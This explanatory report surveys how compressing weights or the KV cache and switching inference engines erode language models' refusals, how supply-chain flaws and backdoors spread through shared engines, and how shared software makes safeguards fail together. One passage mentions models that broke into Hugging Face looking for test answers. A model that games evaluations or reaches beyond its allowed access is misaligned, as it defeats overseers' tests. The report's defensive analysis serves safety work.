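Many companies and individuals run compressed models, most often with each weight stored in about 4 bits instead of 16. They may check that the compressed model still writes well and assume that it still refuses dangerous requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on 51 combinations of six models and various compression levels and methods. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) left the weights unchanged and compressed the KV cache, the engine's working memory of the conversation so far, whereas Pape and colleagues changed only the engine.

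| Study | Model | What changed | Response to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B | Weights to 4 bits, GPTQ method | Refused 68 points less often |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 3B | Weights to 4 bits, AWQ method | Refused 23 points less often |
| Kadadekar | Six models | Weights to about 4 bits, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M | Refusals changed by less than 3 points |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | Weights to 4 bits, MLX software | Complied 10 points less often |
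| Xu and colleagues | A Qwen model | KV cache to 8 bits, vLLM | 30% of refusals became compliance |
| Pape and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Engine only | Success of jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points |

Ordinary quality tests did not reveal these losses. Of the 11 models that Kadadekar tested with AWQ or GPTQ, seven refused 12 to 68 points less often while a measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. The worst of them scored more than eight points higher on quality. All six original models were small, with at most about 7 billion weights, and language models judged most of the answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on about 90 percent of the answers it checked and did not change the classification of any of the seven.

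In two studies of Llama 3.2 3B, one 4-bit copy became more compliant and the other less. The studies used different prompts and different compression methods, and the difference in compression may be enough to explain the opposite results. Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would change refusals. Compression rounds each weight up or down, which leaves a pattern of rounding errors. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated effect. The specific pattern of errors therefore caused the change, and everyone who downloads the same compressed file gets the same pattern. A popular repackager such as lmstudio-community could unknowingly pass on such a change to thousands of users.

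Kaya's 4-bit Llama gave fewer harmful answers, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the change may not be an improvement. Q4_K_M did not shift refusals in either model that Kaya tested with it, which fits Kadadekar's finding. But Kadadekar still rejected one of six Q4_K_M models after further checks, so using the format does not guarantee that a model will pass.

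The KV cache results concern an engine setting, which a company can change without touching the model file. vLLM can store the cache in either of two 8-bit formats. The less precise format turned 30.3 percent of the Qwen model's refusals into compliance, while the more precise one turned 7.1 percent. Xu and colleagues counted only changes from refusal to compliance, so random instability would also raise their figures. Instability probably explains little here, because a simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values changed only 0.2 percent of refusals.

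Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to how compression distributes precision across the cache. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, with 15 steps between the lowest and the highest. If the numbers in one part of the cache range over 150 units, each step covers 10 units, and another part whose numbers vary by only 3 units may round to a single value. Any information the second part held about whether to refuse is then lost. Overall text quality may hardly suffer, because it depends on many other parts. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3 percent.

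Larger models held up better. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, and a Qwen model with 72 billion collapsed only at 2 bits. Giving each part of the cache its own scale can restore many of the lost refusals, but it does not work in models whose important information is in the parts with the widest range. For those models, Xu and colleagues recommend leaving the most sensitive layers uncompressed. Their procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals.

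The engine comparison tested the safety of two models. Jailbreak success against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted jailbreaks consistently. Changing the engine therefore does not always matter, but a company cannot tell in advance from the weights whether it will. Pape and colleagues also cite 2026 security research in which attackers exploited numerical differences between platforms to activate a backdoor. A model with such a backdoor could pass its tests on one machine and misbehave on another.

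### Which engines most systems run

A count of inference engines can be falsely reassuring because it gives an abandoned project the same weight as vLLM. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines in January 2026, but 44 of them had gone six months without a change to their main code. The total also includes 51 commercial services and 28 routers, which pass requests on to other services.

The same study examined 9,018 research papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without code, 820 named an engine. Transformers accounted for 39 percent of these and vLLM for 18 percent. The configuration-file flaw fixed in Transformers in March 2026 was therefore also a vulnerability in an engine that many researchers use.

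Companies with many customers have a strong reason to choose an engine faster than Transformers. On one chip, Transformers ran a Qwen model with 30 billion weights at 12 tokens a second, compared with 127 for vLLM and 137 for SGLang. Other server software tends to support vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Nvidia connected a new memory service to all three, and a gateway described by PyTorch also works with them. On personal computers, llama.cpp and its file format are probably the most common choice. These examples suggest which engines developers consider important, but there seem to be no public figures for how many deployed models each one runs.

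The gateway could also concentrate risk further, because it prepares images for models on all three engines. A mistake in its code could change what all those models receive.

### One flaw copied between engines

A backup engine protects a company from a fault in its main engine only if the two do not share the faulty code. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), a report from the security company Oligo, traced one unsafe pattern through several engines. Large models often run as several processes that exchange messages, and many engines use the ZeroMQ library for this. The affected engines used a convenient function in its Python version that reads incoming messages with pickle. Since loading a pickle can run code, anyone able to send a message to an exposed engine could take over the server.

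Oligo first found the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. A graph of declared dependencies would not show these links because it leaves out copied code.

Each project also needed its own repair. Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024. In May 2025, vLLM made a newer version of its core the default, and Nvidia added a check on incoming messages. Modular fixed its server in June. When Lumelsky's report appeared that November, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. SGLang listed xAI, LinkedIn and several cloud companies among its adopters.

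It is less clear how many servers an attacker could have reached. Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and identified some as belonging to production AI servers. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so many of the other connections may have been unrelated to AI. The severity of Meta's original flaw is also open to dispute, since The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

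Lumelsky does not list llama.cpp among the affected engines. It is written mainly in C++ and makes little use of Python's pickle, so as a backup for vLLM it probably protects against this kind of flaw better than SGLang does.

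## What pinning, signing, scanning and mirrors prevent

Teams can protect themselves against faults in shared software in several ways, such as using a second inference engine. Most protections stop one kind of failure but not others, and some make another kind worse. The left-pad outage, for example, lasted longer for projects that required an exact version.

### Exact versions and hashes

A team that pins a dependency gets a new release only when someone on the team chooses it. Pinning was enough to protect against the LiteLLM attack of March 2026. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, by Comet, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that every repository in the company's audit that used a lock file had kept a safe version.

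Pinning only a version number leaves a gap, because one release can consist of several files, such as one for each operating system. PyPI used to let publishers add files to a release of any age, so someone with a stolen publisher's token could have added a malicious file to a version people had trusted for years. A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, closes this gap because an installer that has the right hash will reject any other file. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM warns that the common command `pip freeze` records versions without hashes, so its output is not a secure lock file. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post quoted by Willison (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap.

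Pinning only a project's direct dependencies protects it much less. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated how the dependencies of npm packages and GitHub projects changed over 12 months in *Pinning Is Futile*. As expected, projects that pinned their direct dependencies had more outdated and vulnerable code. But those with at least 498 total dependencies, about a quarter of the GitHub projects, were also more exposed to malicious updates. The pinned packages still accepted new versions of their own dependencies. When version rules conflict, npm can also install two copies of the same package, and the extra copy probably brings in more packages that can change.

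A lock file avoids this problem for a finished application because it pins the whole dependency chain. The equivalent for models is to pin every file to a commit hash. Hinds and Kammel scanned 1,668 repositories and found only two that did this.

### Waiting before an update

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set age. It works if somebody discovers a malicious release and the registry withdraws it before the wait ends. A one-day wait would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks. The fake torchtriton package was available for about five days, the xz backdoor for 33 and the malicious event-stream code for two and a half months. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which left malicious code available for less than a week.

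GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that waiting to install new releases does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. For a compromised build system, how much waiting helps depends on how soon somebody notices. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October used the official release process, but a short wait would still have been enough to avoid the attack.

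Until recently, few projects used a cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135, or about 9 percent, adopted a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026, and most chose seven days. In another repository, which the study excluded, the cooldown had no effect because the owner had entered the wrong name for the setting. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default, as Willison noted. These settings cover packages but not models from Hugging Face.

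*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait before installing new releases rely on others to install the bad ones and get hacked first. This happened in the March LiteLLM attack, which FutureSearch discovered on an infected laptop. But security researchers also scan new PyPI releases and can find malware without being hacked. If everyone waited, these scans would have to find nearly all of the malware.

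### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages or models it uses. If an author deletes the original, the company's builds still work. A mirror of a model has to include its settings files as well as its weights. Some users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the weights but could not load them without those files.

A mirror that copies new releases immediately would have copied the malicious LiteLLM versions, and could have kept serving them after PyPI removed the originals. Some mirrors therefore delay new versions. Cloudsmith, which sells private registries, lets a company set one waiting period for all its developers instead of configuring each machine. Mirrors can also preserve evidence of a package's origin. For example, Pulp, a program for running mirrors, can copy provenance records from PyPI.

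### Trusted publishing and build provenance

Many maintainers publish packages from an automated build system that stores a PyPI token. The token stays valid for a long time, so a thief can use it weeks later from another computer. With trusted publishing, the maintainer instead registers the build process with PyPI, which gives that process a new, short-lived token for each release.

The build process can also attach an attestation, a signed statement that links the published file to the source repository and exact commit it came from. PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any it cannot verify (PyPI, 2024). The attestation also goes into a public log, which makes it harder for an attacker, even one who controls PyPI, to alter a file unnoticed. SLSA provenance, a more detailed kind of attestation, also describes how the build system made the file, according to deps.dev's *Introducing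 PyPI digital attestation support*.

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, according to PyPI (2025). That is roughly 7 percent of the packages on the registry. Trusted publishers accounted for more than 20 percent of the files uploaded that year, so these projects were more active than average. About 17 percent of uploads had an attestation. The two upload shares are close because most projects already using trusted publishing could add attestations with no extra work, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains. Neither figure measures how many users check an attestation before installing a package.

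Trusted publishing would have made the March attack on LiteLLM harder, because the attackers published with a stolen PyPI token. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing afterwards, but in October an attacker got control of the new release process and used it to build and sign a malicious version. The signature correctly identified LiteLLM's own build system as the source. Jia Tan's signatures on xz were also genuine. A signature can prove which person or process produced a file, but it offers no protection when the legitimate signer is the attacker or when an attacker controls the signing process.

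### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing standard. The model publisher's software hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. After downloading the model, a user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list.

Suppose acme signs its translation model. If a thief steals acme's Hugging Face token and replaces the weights, the hashes no longer match, and anyone who checks will reject the model. The altered model passes if the thief can also sign as acme, and so does a model that acme backdoored before signing. An impostor can sign a fake model under their own name, so users also have to know which signer to expect. Public logs of signatures help acme detect a stolen identity, because it can search them for signatures it did not make.

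Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that attackers can then change the templates and configuration files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder prevents this. Compressing a model changes its weights, so the original signature cannot cover the compressed copy, a gap that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) names in its title. Whoever compresses the model can sign the new copy, but users then have to trust that signer.

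Signing is quick for small models. In tests of one signing program, a Llama model with 8 billion weights took about 1.5 seconds and one with 405 billion took 32 minutes. Nearly all of that time went into calculating hashes, which every user has to repeat.

Adoption of signing is low. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with a personal key, but Jiang and colleagues (2023) and Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) found signatures on fewer than 2 percent of models. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue with the OpenSSF standard. These signatures protect a company only if its servers check them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up that check themselves.

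### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for an AI system lists its packages, models, datasets and other components in a form software can search. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, has a version for machine learning. The list can shorten the response to an attack but does not block one. With complete lists, companies could have found their copies of the flawed Log4j package much faster in 2021.

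A full list of an AI system's software and model components is hard to compile. Most models on Hugging Face do not name a base model, and engine developers copy code from one another without declaring it. A customer who rents a model through an API cannot see which engine or compiler the provider uses. There seem to be no public figures on how many companies keep such lists.

### Scanning and isolated loading

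Scanning is the most widely deployed protection for models. Nguyen and colleagues report that Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025. Coverage is still uneven, and most fine-tuned versions of one popular flagged model had never been scanned. Scanners also raise many false alarms. They check for dangerous code, so they will not detect an engine that rounds numbers incorrectly.

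Because a scanner may miss something, a team can first load an unfamiliar model in a container that has no passwords and no internet access. If the file runs malicious code, there is nothing in the container to steal and no way to send data out. The team can then copy out only the weights, in the safetensors format. This works well for the Hydra flaws, where the danger comes from loading the model. It does not remove a backdoor in the weights, which is copied out with them. Isolation is also impractical for a program like LiteLLM's proxy, which needs keys and an internet connection to work.

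### A second engine or source

A company can keep a backup engine ready, or send a small share of requests to two engines and compare the answers. Comparison is one of the few ways to find a numerical defect that causes no error message. Small differences between engines are normal, so the company has to compare scores over many requests instead of checking for identical text. The comparison won't reveal a fault that both engines inherit from the same compiler or CUDA library. A second source for model files has the same limitation if it copied them from the first.

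### Which measures stop which failures

The table gives the likely result for a team that was already using each measure correctly. An "altered model" is one whose weights an attacker replaced after the team chose it.

| Measure | left-pad | xz | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Hydra flaws | Altered model | Numerical defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions and hashes | No | Until the next update | Yes | No | Yes | Until the next update |
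| Waiting a week | No | No | Yes | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Private mirror | Yes | No | If it holds new versions | No | Yes | No |
| Trusted publishing and provenance | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signed models | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless the thief can sign | No |
| Bill of materials | No | Faster cleanup | Faster cleanup | Faster cleanup | Faster cleanup | Faster cleanup |
| Scanning | No | No | Sometimes | No | Rarely | No |
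| Isolated loading | No | No | Rarely | Limits damage | No | No |
| Second engine or source | Yes | No | No | No | Sometimes | If independent |

The xz attack is the hardest of these to prevent, because Jia Tan had the authority to publish. Provenance would have helped somewhat. If distributors had accepted only archives built from the public repository, Tan would have had to put the whole attack where other programmers could read it, though they might still have missed it.

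Pinning does not protect against the Hydra flaws, because they were in ordinary releases of NeMo and the other libraries. A team that had pinned an old version of NeMo would have kept the flaw until it upgraded.

### Pinning against patching

Pinned software stays vulnerable to every flaw discovered after the team chose its version. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that 232,836 of 1,077,946 npm packages, or 22 percent, depended on at least one vulnerable package. It attributes the long exposure mainly to developers who are slow to install fixes, not to maintainers who are slow to publish them. The 22 percent figure probably overstates the danger, because many programs never run the vulnerable code.

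AI has made this conflict worse by finding flaws faster than many teams can test the fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). By mid-November, researchers and companies across the industry had disclosed 100,000 flaws that year, about 310 a day. A security executive told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that companies now install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing.

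That same week, the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) connected hurried patching to a series of outages at large organizations. The best evidence is from the US National Security Agency, where some systems failed to restart after patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI had helped find the PHP flaws. The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government and the companies said there was no sign that the outages were connected. Hurried patches caused some of the disruption but may not explain most of it. None of the reported outages came from a machine learning package.

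In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) complains that a waiting period delays security fixes further. Dependabot reduces this problem by skipping the wait for security updates, but only when they are identified as such. Hugging Face fixed the configuration flaw in Transformers 81 days before the official record appeared, so a tool that relied on such records would have treated the fix as routine. A three-day wait would then have delayed the fix by three days, whereas a team that pinned its version until an official warning appeared would have gone without the fix for nearly three months.

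Teams can pin everything by hash, review ordinary updates every week or so, and install a fix immediately if attackers are using the flaw or if the team's own program exposes it. Of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about four a day. The list of exploited flaws helps teams judge what is urgent, but a flaw is added only after somebody has been attacked. Teams can install even an urgent patch on a few servers first, so that a bad one does not stop the whole service.

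### The case for concentration

If everyone uses the same component, one repair or one safer default can protect them all. About 9 percent of the popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had turned on a cooldown themselves. GitHub then changed the default in Dependabot, which handles more than 65 percent of dependency-management activity on the site. A registry can also withdraw a bad release for everyone. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 66 percent of malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day.

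Simulations by He and colleagues suggest that if just 100 carefully selected npm packages pinned their dependencies, malicious updates would spread to nearly 30 percent fewer packages on average. The reduction could reach 75 percent if npm let packages pass their full list of pinned versions to the projects that install them.

This argument assumes that somebody pays for the work at the central registry. PyPI handled 2.56 trillion requests in 2025 but has only one full-time safety engineer, helped by volunteers, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Paying for a few more engineers there might protect more people than creating a second registry would.

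Popular packages also have more people who might notice a problem, but this gives limited protection. If every download of a bad release has the same small chance of leading to a report, a popular package gets its first report sooner than an obscure one, but after the same average number of downloads. Popularity increases the harm after that report, because more people download the bad release while the registry is responding.

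In March 2026, users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions about 62,000 times before the first report and another 56,000 times between the report and the quarantine. If ten equally popular packages had divided LiteLLM's users and an attacker had taken over one, the first report would still have come after about 62,000 downloads, but after 13 hours instead of 79 minutes. Downloads between the report and the quarantine would have fallen to about 5,600, reducing the total by a little over 40 percent. Users as a whole would be worse off with ten packages if attackers succeeded more than about 1.75 times as often, which is possible because each project would have less money and fewer people to defend it. The calculation is rough, since an automated build server is much less likely to report a problem than a person with a frozen laptop.

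Running two different inference engines also costs more money, because a company has to test and patch both. The two may still share flaws. vLLM and SGLang, for example, contained the same unsafe code, and each needed its own repair.

Better data could settle much of this. Researchers would need to know how often attackers take over popular and less popular packages, and how many people install each bad release before it is removed. GitHub's database added more than 6,500 reports of npm malware in the year to May 2026, but many of these probably concern new fake packages rather than takeovers of trusted ones. Researchers could also run the same tests on several pairs of engines and count how often both engines in a pair have the same fault. If vLLM and SGLang usually fail the same tests, a company that runs both would do better to run only one and spend the savings on testing it thoroughly.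 If they rarely do, the second engine is probably worth its cost for services where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

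## What shared dependencies do to a safety claim about a deployed model

Suppose a bank tests its support chatbot on 1,000 harmful requests, and the chatbot refuses 990. The bank may tell its regulator that the model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, but that figure applies to one set of weights, run with a particular chat template, inference engine version, settings and chips, and scored by a particular program. Another company could run a model of the same name and get a different result, and the bank's own figure may stop being true after an update.

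### What a test result covers

In an extreme example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), Qwen3-8B solved 93.18 percent of 1,319 school mathematics problems when it could write up to 1,024 tokens, and 0.08 percent when the same weights were limited to eight. A tester would notice the eight-token limit because almost every answer broke off early, but other mistakes are harder to see. Scoring one saved set of answers with three different rules for finding the final number gave results from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. In another experiment, changing only one engine's attention code altered the text of the answers to 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

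An average can hide how much has changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 57.5 to 47.5 percent when the prompt left out its chat template and included three worked examples. That is a net loss of 20 problems, but the result changed on 64, with 42 newly wrong and 22 newly right. Compressing the model changed about as many results. Refusals could shift in the same way, so after an update the bank's chatbot could still refuse 990 requests but answer a different ten.

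Changing the engine affects comparisons between models less than it affects their exact scores. In the experiments by Pape and colleagues, the models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, largely because the gaps between them were wide. A claim that one model refuses more often than another may therefore remain true after a change of engine, even if the exact refusal rates change.

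Pape and colleagues recommend that people who run a model themselves report the engine and its version, the exact model file, its precision, the hardware, the template and the settings. Customers of a commercial service cannot see most of this, so they should record the provider, the model identifier, the date and any system fingerprint the service returns, and repeat important tests. Many researchers report less than this, and only 63 percent of 6,098 GitHub repositories that accompanied papers listed their dependencies.

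### Which changes need a new test

A change can affect a safety result if it alters what the model reads, how the engine computes the answer, or what other software does with that answer.

| Change | Effect on earlier results | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New host or mirror, identical hashes | None | Check the hashes |
| New client library that sends the same requests | None expected | Compare the requests |
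| New engine version, driver or chip | May shift slightly | A paired test, including refusals |
| New template, parser or sampling defaults | Void for the behavior they affect | Refusal and tool-use tests |
| New weights, compression or cache precision | Void | All safety tests |
| Unannounced update by a provider | Unknown | Scheduled tests on the live service |
| Stolen credentials | Behavior results may stand, but security assumptions fail | Security review and file checks |

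Moving to a different engine usually belongs in two rows at once, because the new engine brings its own defaults.

A paired test sends the same saved requests to the old and new configurations and counts how many outcomes switch between refusal and compliance. If none of n requests switches, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A test of 300 requests with no switches can rule out a rate above about 1 percent, and a test of 3,000 can rule out a rate above about 0.1 percent. In Kadadekar's experiments, different batch conditions changed about 0.16 percent of outcomes, which the smaller test would probably miss. A short paired test also lets a team install an urgent security fix the same day and finish the longer tests afterwards.

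Stolen credentials can undermine a safety claim even if the model's answers don't change. The attackers who took over LiteLLM designed their releases to copy keys, so a refusal test on an infected server could have given the same result as before. But the bank's safety claim also depends on outsiders being unable to switch off its filter or edit its logs, and someone with the right keys could do both.

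Companies that rent a model have less control over the evidence for their safety claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a third party may update the model without involving the system's owner, which undermines the traditional assumption that a tested configuration stays fixed.

### When two safeguards fail together

The bank's chatbot has two safeguards. The model's training makes it refuse harmful requests, and a separate filter checks its answers. If each one fails on 1 percent of harmful requests and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. The failures may not be independent if both safeguards run on the same engine.

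Engineers in other industries often estimate this with the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace it to K. N. Fleming in 1975. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component in the group. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, both fail with a probability of about

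βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1 percent and β at 0.1, the first term (common cause) contributes 0.1 percent and the second (coincidence) contributes 0.0081 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

| Each safeguard fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, β = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.81% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.108% | 11 times |
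| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 times |

Sharing a component therefore raises the chance of joint failure by the largest factor when the safeguards are good, since weak ones often fail together by chance anyway. Adding a third safeguard with the same common cause would lower the middle figure only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent, while halving β would lower it to 0.059 percent.

Rausand and Lundteigen list "same software" among the features that make components fail together. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives β values of 0.5 to 5 percent for the units that make decisions and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and parts such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary, and it was not designed for language models, so the 0.1 in this example is only an illustration.

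Suppose the bank runs its model and its filter on the same installation of vLLM. A crash would stop both, so no harmful answer would reach a customer. β should therefore count only faults that weaken both safeguards while the service keeps running. A loader flaw that lets an attacker run code could do this, and so could a bad engine setting. One 8-bit cache format made a Qwen model comply with almost a third of the requests it had otherwise refused, and a filter that is itself a language model might lose accuracy under the same setting.

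A shared engine can make two safeguards fail together more often than their average miss rates suggest, even if their misses are independent while a fault lasts. Suppose a faulty engine release runs for 1 percent of the year, and each safeguard misses half of harmful requests during that time instead of the usual 1 percent. If their misses are otherwise independent, both fail on a quarter of harmful requests during the fault, which averages 0.26 percent over the year. Each safeguard alone misses 1.49 percent on average. Multiplying those two averages gives 0.02 percent, less than a tenth of the actual rate.

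Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often filters for AI agents fail together, using 560 actions that a filter should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 percent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 percent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.47. A set of fixed rules missed more on its own, 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent of the actions got past both the rules and one of the models, so pairing that model with the rules worked better than pairing it with the other model. Some of the overlap between the models probably came from actions that were hard for any model to judge, so the 0.47 does not measure shared software.

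*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often favor safety techniques whose failures do not overlap with those of other techniques, even if they fail somewhat more often. Buying a second model from another company only partly avoids overlapping failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent.

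The software that combines several safeguards can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read hazard warnings for nine chemicals from saved web pages and took a majority vote. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, while the vote made one. By their calculation, a voting program that itself failed 5 percent of the time would largely erase the vote's advantage over the second-best model, and adding more models would not help. In a chatbot, a proxy such as LiteLLM may pass on the filter's result, so a bug in the proxy could make a working filter useless.

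### From one bank to a hundred

Suppose a hundred banks each have a 1 percent chance of a serious chatbot failure each year. On average, one chatbot fails per year, whether or not the banks share software. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 63 percent, but the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If every failure comes from one shared engine, all hundred chatbots fail together in one year out of a hundred, on average, and none fail in the other 99.

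Each bank could truthfully report the same risk whether the banks fail separately or all at once. Customers and regulators still have a reason to prefer separate failures, because people can turn to another bank when one fails, and the few engineers who understand the engine can repair one system at a time. Shared software also lets an attacker target a hundred banks with the effort needed to target one.

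Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice that lets one disease destroy a whole harvest. In a 2021 mathematical model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, a shared algorithm for ranking job applicants can be more accurate than any firm's own judgment, so each firm has a reason to adopt it. But the firms then make the same mistakes, and together they can end up with worse hires than if each had used its own, less accurate ranking. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern to base models in 2022. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their work as suggesting that when organizations use the same base model or training data, the same people are more likely to be rejected everywhere.

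*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that share components tend to make more similar errors. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimated excess agreement can nearly disappear depending on what the analyst treats as independent. Two models that fail the same question may share a flaw, or the question may just be hard. Shared software faults are easier to confirm, because engineers can check whether two companies run the same faulty version of vLLM.

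Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared hiring algorithm does not leave more people jobless. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people miss out under any system, and an applicant the first firm ranks second may well get the next job. They accept that several different algorithms together contain more information than one algorithm of equal quality, but reply that a single algorithm could combine them all, if that proves practical.

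This defense works for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, an applicant would be more likely to find a job when the firms used different algorithms. A safety filter also uses a fixed threshold. One bank's failure to stop a harmful request does not make another bank's filter stop it, and a prompt that gets past one copy of a filter will probably get past the rest.

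### The tests share parts too

A company can also be wrong about its safeguards because the test everyone uses is faulty. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) scored institutions by the citations and GitHub stars of the benchmarks they had helped create. The top three institutions had nearly half of the total score, and the leader had 31 percent. By comparison, the most prolific model developer had produced 17 percent of the models in the data.

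Those figures conflict with others in the same paper. It reports an HHI of 0.042 for institutions, but a 31 percent share would alone contribute 0.096. With an HHI of 0.042, the largest institution could hold at most about 20 percent, and the top three about 36 percent together. The Gini coefficient is 0.89 in the text and 0.675 in a table. A language model also guessed the authors' institutions. A few institutions probably do have most of the influence over benchmarks, but the paper does not establish that testing is more concentrated than model development.

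An error in a shared scoring program can harm some claims more than others. If the program marks 5 percent of refusals as compliance for every model, the ranking of models may stay about right. The error matters more when a company promises its regulator a 99 percent refusal rate, because that claim depends on the absolute number. This kind of error can be large, since Verma's three scoring rules differed by almost 36 percentage points on identical text.

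The hub is also part of the testing system. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and a model that finds them can get a high score regardless of its abilities.

### What safety cases say about dependencies

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

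The reviewers could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also found no assurance that DeepMind controlled later changes, and without that assurance, results for one version do not carry over to the next. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances, checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests.

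The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, though it may have been exploratory research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They recommend that developers list the versions of the model and its monitors, the relevant configuration, and the changes that would invalidate the argument. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. This rule concerns capability, but a faulty engine could weaken a safeguard without making the model more capable.

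The safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks can have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50 percent for stating its assumptions, because the developer acknowledged that its safety cases would need many assumptions but did not list them.

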